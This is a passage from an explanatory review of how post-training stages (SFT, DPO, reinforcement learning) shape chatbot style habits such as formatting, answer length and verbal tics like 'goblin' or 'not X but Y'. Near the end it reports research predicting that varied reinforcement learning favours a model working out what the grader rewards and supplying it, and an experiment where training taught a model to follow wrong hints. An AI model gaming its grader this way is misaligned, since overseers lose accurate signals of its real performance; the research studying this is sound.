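| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers | 35.1 |
| Olmo before the test | 70.3 |
| Olmo after more SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| Olmo after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

More SFT lowered the score on all ten benchmarks, even though a much stronger model had written the examples. The developers suspect these examples were worse than those Olmo had already learned from. DPO raised the average, although three of the ten scores fell, including instruction following.

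The test shows that the same chosen answers can have opposite effects depending on whether the model imitates them or learns how they differ from worse ones. Because the benchmarks measure ability rather than style, the test can't show which method makes answers longer or adds more formatting.

### Style from the example answers

Some habits credited to preference training may come from SFT. In the 2023 paper *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues showed how much style SFT can teach by itself. They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training, and got a capable chat model. They argued that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches them which style and format to use.

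In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers were impressed at first, but further tests showed that the models had copied ChatGPT's confident, fluent style without becoming much more accurate. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, so the open models picked up a style shaped by human preferences without preference training.

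Olmo 3's SFT data has a similar origin. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Think version learned from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. R1's training had included reinforcement learning aimed at human preferences. For the Instruct version, the developers replaced older answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. An Olmo SFT checkpoint therefore doesn't show how a model would write without any influence from preference training, and comparing it with the DPO checkpoint shows only what DPO added.

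An experiment by Ettinger and colleagues suggests that SFT data can strongly affect the way a model answers. They added different kinds of examples to a basic SFT mixture for OLMo 2. Adding WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2. None of the other seven additions, which included maths, code and science, raised it above 6.8. WildChat may have improved the content of the answers as well as their style, but scores on most other tests changed little.

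The other result comes from the Instruct model. Its developers started SFT from the Think model, which had already learned from examples with long reasoning, instead of the base model, because this improved the Instruct model's benchmark scores. After this second round of SFT, the model gave succinct answers with no trace of the reasoning format, even though the second round used much less data than the first. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it used 3.4 billion tokens, compared with 45.4 billion in the first round.

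### Habits that last through later stages

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced some of Tülu 3's odder habits to its SFT data. Developers build such data from many datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach a particular skill. A chunk can contain accidental patterns, and the model learns those too.

To find the source of a habit, the researchers had a language model describe ten attributes of every prompt and answer in Tülu 3's SFT data. When Tülu 3 gave a strange answer, they identified the attributes that made it strange and looked up the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the data. They counted which features occurred most often in the prompts paired with those answers. For instance, Tülu 3 sometimes responded to formal language with computer code. The formal word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses came from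 a single coding dataset.

The clearest example is the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 often puts at the end of its solutions to two-part maths problems. The phrase appears in more than 100,000 of its SFT examples, including 93% of those that number the two parts. Murray and colleagues trained new models on different mixtures of these examples, with and without the phrase. Models wrote the phrase less often when more of their SFT examples omitted it, and never when all of them did, as we would expect from imitation.

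Length can depend on SFT data in the same way. Some of Tülu 3's SFT examples involve extracting information from a passage, with labels such as "Context:" and a very short answer. The researchers put 1,500 reasoning questions into this layout without asking for short answers. The finished Tülu 3 model wrote 70% fewer tokens on average, often giving a single word instead of its working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, hardly changed. DPO may have made Tülu 3's answers longer in general, but the model still answered briefly when a prompt resembled these examples.

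Murray and colleagues also tracked three behaviours across the 8-billion-parameter model's SFT, DPO and final checkpoints: giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian, writing code without an introduction when the prompt contained "Write a Python function", and using a particular form of maths solution when a question had an elaborate story around it. For each behaviour, they compared how often it appeared for prompts with and without its trigger.

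The habits grew stronger in some cases and weaker in others, but none disappeared. The researchers found no simple way to predict the changes, and suggested looking at which features the DPO pairs favoured. Three habits are too few for a general rule, and all three depend on unusual prompts. The results don't show where ordinary headings and lists come from, such as the lists that appeared in Tülu 3's answers about RLHF only after DPO.

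### Comparisons of base and finished models

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) found that the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B used less formatting than the base model, which suggests that reinforcement learning does not always add formatting. Across ten essays, the base model used a total of 28 headings, bullet points, numbered lists and bold phrases (3.4 per thousand words), while the instruct model used five (0.5 per thousand words).

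But these rates are unreliable. In another part of the study, the same instruct model wrote essays of the same length and used 1.9 of these features per thousand words, more than three times the earlier rate. The base model still used more, but the gap was about half as large. Essays also need few lists. Because the prompts asked for about 1,000 words, the test can't show whether training changes answer length. Freeburg uses "RLHF" as shorthand for everything developers do to a model after pretraining, so SFT may have caused the decline.

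The study's larger test covered 12 finished models from five companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 used just over six of the formatting features per thousand words, and Claude Opus 4.6 used about one. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B used none. When the prompt asked for plain prose, the rate was zero for every model except Claude Haiku 3.5, which used 0.9 per thousand words. Freeburg argues that models first learn to use formatting from web text and that each company's later training then strengthens or weakens this tendency. The Llama result fits the claim that later training can weaken it. Testing whether later training strengthened it in GPT-4.1 would require the base model, which OpenAI hasn't released.

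*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared four pairs of base and instruct models using a broader set of 24 features, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "in conclusion". Each model wrote 1,000 responses to 15 prompts. The table shows how often the features appeared in the responses compared with their frequency in a large sample of text similar to pretraining data, averaged over all 24. A value of 1 would mean they were equally common in both.

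| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mahapatra concluded that instruction tuning and RLHF don't cause the typical AI style. That conclusion is too strong, because the average more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and a few extreme features can make a difference in averages very hard to detect.

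OLMo's instruct model used headings about 2,100 times as often as the comparison text, and this one feature accounts for more than four-fifths of the model's average. The ratio is so large mainly because headings almost never appeared in the comparison text. The model's rate works out at roughly one heading per thousand words, only about 2.6 times the rate in the Pile, the collection of text that Mahapatra used as the baseline for other companies' models.

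Mahapatra thinks the prompts matter more than the training. All 15 asked for formal writing, such as an analysis of remote work or climate change, and people use more headings and lists in formal documents than in ordinary text. This could explain why base models scored so highly, but not why three of the four instruct models scored even higher on the same prompts.

The base model Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into", a phrase many people associate with chatbots, 178 times as often as it appears in the Pile, and more often than any of the finished models in the study did. The Pile dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, whereas Llama 3.1's training data runs to late 2023. The model may therefore have learned the phrase from chatbot-written text, though Mahapatra didn't test this.

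In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) partly avoided this problem by including davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model. They compare it to steel made before the first atomic tests, which scientists value because it is free of radioactive contamination. They had 16 models continue human-written texts, including fiction, journalism and academic writing, from the first 500 words. They used 67 grammatical features to measure how closely each continuation matched the original author's.

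In English, base models often matched the human style better than finished models. The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall, and davinci-002 also did well. This suggests that later training makes models less able to adapt to a given style, but it doesn't show which stage is responsible. Continuing someone else's story is also a different task from answering a question.

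The prompts also differed. The base models continued the text they were given, but the finished models tended to summarise it or answer questions in it, so the researchers told the finished models to continue in the same style for at least 5,000 words. Such instructions can change a model's style considerably. In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo with ChatGPT's long standard instructions wrote more like several GPT-4 models than like itself with short instructions.

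Olmo 3 RL-Zero avoids some of these problems because its developers apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT first. Ettinger and colleagues used this method to train two early base models on maths problems. The two models had been trained on different data late in their initial training. One model's responses grew longer as it learned to check its work and go back over mistakes. The other model's earlier data contained too little reasoning, and its responses stayed about the same length.

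## 2025–2026: how a rewarded verbal habit spreads

Longer answers and extra lists can have several causes at once, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A single odd word is easier to trace, because a text search finds every use and a sudden rise suggests a specific cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows one such word from users' complaints back to a particular reward.

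### Tracing "goblin" to a reward

The company first looked into the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar with them, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The words usually appeared in metaphors, and the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

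The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to Gizmodo, some users complained that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation". OpenAI found that most of the mentions came from users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

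This gap doesn't prove that training was responsible. The instructions encouraged whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited.

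The comparison shows that answers with these words earned more reward, but not that the words were the reason, since those answers may also have been more playful in other ways. Zhang and colleagues' method of removing one feature and leaving the rest of the answer unchanged could separate the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. The habit could have grown either way, because reinforcement learning makes the whole of a rewarded answer more likely, including any mention of goblins.

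OpenAI then tracked both words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, yet mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without it. The rates themselves could still be very different. If 1 in 100 Nerdy responses and 1 in 10,000 other responses initially mentioned goblins, a tenfold rise would bring those rates to 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, so a change that makes a word more likely in one setting can easily make it more likely in another.

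### The loop into supervised training

The habit could also spread through training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, and some of the high-scoring outputs happen to contain a distinctive word. The model starts to use the word more often. If developers then reuse the model's outputs as SFT examples, the model also learns the word by imitation and uses it even more often.

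When the company searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

A verbal habit can compound when each new model is trained on its predecessor's outputs. Suppose SFT reproduces a habit at exactly the rate in its examples, and each round of reinforcement learning doubles that rate. The third model in the chain ends at eight times the original rate, compared with twice the original rate if every model starts from the same human-written examples. Removing the reward after the third model would stop the growth, but a fourth model trained on the third one's outputs would still have the habit at the higher rate.

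This makes it hard to separate the effects of SFT on a model's style from those of reinforcement learning. Anyone who found mentions of goblins in an SFT checkpoint's output might attribute them to the example answers, even though the word was in those answers because of a reward used on an earlier model. SFT data written by other companies' models, like much of Olmo 3's, raises the same problem.

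SFT can also affect how fast a habit grows later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for training with GRPO, in which a behaviour's gain per batch, measured on a logarithmic scale, is

$$\Delta = k\,p\,\bar A.$$

Here $p$ is the share of outputs with the behaviour, $\bar A$ is their average advantage, and $k$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe. If two behaviours have the same average advantage, one that appears in 10% of outputs gets ten times the push of one that appears in 1%. The developers made more accurate predictions of how behaviours would change when they combined how common each one was after SFT with how much the reward favoured it. They studied safety-relevant behaviours rather than verbal tics, but the same reasoning suggests that goblins in the SFT data could speed up the habit's growth wherever a reward still favoured it.

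### The fixes, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training data that contained them.

But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction against it to the developer prompt. This only suppresses the habit, and OpenAI published a command for users who want to run Codex without the instruction.

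All of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own audit. The company could examine rewards and training data that outsiders can't see, but it doesn't report the words' actual frequency, the number of datasets or the size of the difference in reward. The evidence that the reward encouraged the habit is also stronger than the evidence that the loop reinforced it. OpenAI measured which outputs the reward favoured. It also found creature words in the SFT data, but didn't report how much they added to the habit. Training one model with those examples and another without them would show how much.

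### Growth without a reward of its own

A habit doesn't need its own reward to spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how reinforcement learning can increase a trait that merely tends to accompany whatever earns reward. They use the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which for any trait visible in the output reduces to

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

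$T$ is the average level of the trait, and $s$ measures the trait in one answer, for example 1 if it mentions a goblin and 0 if it doesn't. $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. The covariance is positive when the answers that become likelier tend to have the trait. If 1% of answers mention goblins and a step makes those answers 10% likelier on average, the share rises to 1.1%.

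Suppose that half of a model's answers are playful, and that 2% of the playful answers and 0.4% of the others mention a goblin, so 1.2% of all answers do. If a reward for playfulness alone raises the playful share to 90%, goblin mentions rise to 1.84%, an increase of about half, even though mentioning goblins doesn't affect the reward. Even if every answer became playful, only 2% would mention goblins, unless the reward also favoured playful answers that mention goblins over those that don't.

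Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they trained with GRPO on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint suggesting an answer, and the hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. Only correct answers earned reward. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Estimates from the equation closely matched the measured change.

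The equation is true by definition once the answers' probabilities are known, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. The equation also doesn't explain why a trait and a reward go together. The reason is obvious in this experiment, where following a mostly correct hint helps the model get the answer right, but mentioning a goblin has no such use.

### Whether raters prefer the overused words

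OpenAI's reward came from an unusual product feature, but many people suspect that human raters' preferences are behind more common chatbot words, such as "delve" and "intricate". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) looks for evidence of this by comparing the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B. Both models continued the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT's release.

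Each model produced more than two million words. "Firstly" appeared 2.4 times per million words in the base model's text and 119.2 times in the instruct model's, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. "Nuanced" had the largest percentage increase, but the base model had used it only about once. The instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and 813 of those were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

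The instruct model had been through SFT and safety training as well as DPO. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause because nobody had linked the other stages to overused words. That is weak support, particularly since Murray and colleagues later traced some of Tülu 3's verbal habits to its SFT data.

Their second experiment tested raters directly. They had the instruct model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, and scored each version by how many of the overused words it contained and how sharply the use of those words had risen. They left out versions with notorious words such as "delve", which raters might recognise. They then chose 30 pairs of versions with nearly equal lengths but very different scores.

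The researchers recruited 400 people, most in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. They kept 4,039 ratings after excluding people who failed attention checks, answered too quickly or completed too few items. Raters chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

This result is significant in a simple test ($p < 0.01$), but that test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allowed for differences between people and between pairs. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the data are quite compatible with a true preference of 50%. Juzek and Ward report a significant result from this analysis, but they tested the estimate against zero rather than 50%.

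If the preference is real, optimisation could still amplify it, since with a small β the tilting formula turned a preference of almost the same size into a twelvefold change. But the pairs differed in many words, and the researchers chose them for their large differences, so the preference for any one word is probably weaker. That makes it harder to attribute a fiftyfold rise in "firstly" to raters alone. Raters may also turn against a word once it stands out. When the word-heavy version contained "nuanced", they chose that version 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs, though the researchers noticed this only afterwards.

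### The "not X but Y" construction

Readers also associate chatbots with sentences that reject one idea to assert another, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey." Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, attributes the habit mainly to promotional writing on the web and to RLHF, arguing that raters like emphatic answers. Boggia acknowledges that this is an inference. The study compares finished models with people, not a model before and after preference training.

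Boggia reports two small training experiments in Italian. The first used DPO on 570 pairs in which the chosen answer avoided the construction. The model learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but its use of the construction in new text rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. The second used SFT on the plain answers from 797 pairs, and the rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7. The experiments used different data, and Boggia reports no significance tests. Still, the second result suggests that imitation can nearly erase a habit wherever it came from, so removing a habit with SFT doesn't show that SFT caused it.

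*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compares training stages for the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y", *bushi X, ershi Y*, using 1,061 Chinese prompts and 12 checkpoints from five families of open models. The construction became more common after SFT in all five families, and more common again after DPO in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families with a DPO checkpoint. In the preference data for those two, the share of answers containing it was 14.7% and 26.5% higher among chosen answers than among rejected ones.

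Reward models may add to the habit. Three of the five that Peng and colleagues tested usually preferred "not X, but Y" to the same sentence rewritten as "Y, not X", even where the context gave no reason to mention X or had already ruled it out. A fourth had a weaker preference, and the fifth favoured the rewritten version.

However, the open models hardly overused the construction. Ten of the 12 checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing and 2.4 to 8.7 in five commercial models. SFT and DPO pushed the open models in the expected direction, but something else in the commercial models' training, perhaps a loop like OpenAI's, must account for most of the excess. The researchers stress that their comparison is observational, so it can't establish which stage or data caused the increase.

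### When a habit spreads across tasks

OpenAI discovered that a habit had already spread beyond the setting where it earned reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that succeed across many environments, such as figuring out what the grader rewards and providing it.

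Some arithmetic helps explain why. If 1,000 training updates are divided equally among 10 tasks, a habit rewarded in only one task gets 100 updates in its favour, while one rewarded in all 10 gets 1,000. With 100 tasks, the first habit gets only 10 and the second still gets 1,000. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier and simpler mathematical model, enough variety in training can similarly make reasoning about reward dominate, even when it starts out very rare.

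The prediction suggests that, for style, varied training would favour habits that a judge rewards nearly everywhere, such as clear layout, over a word rewarded under one personality. But the goblins earned the Nerdy reward in only one setting, and the model also used them in others where that reward didn't apply. How far a habit spreads therefore depends on how the model generalises as well as on how many tasks reward it.
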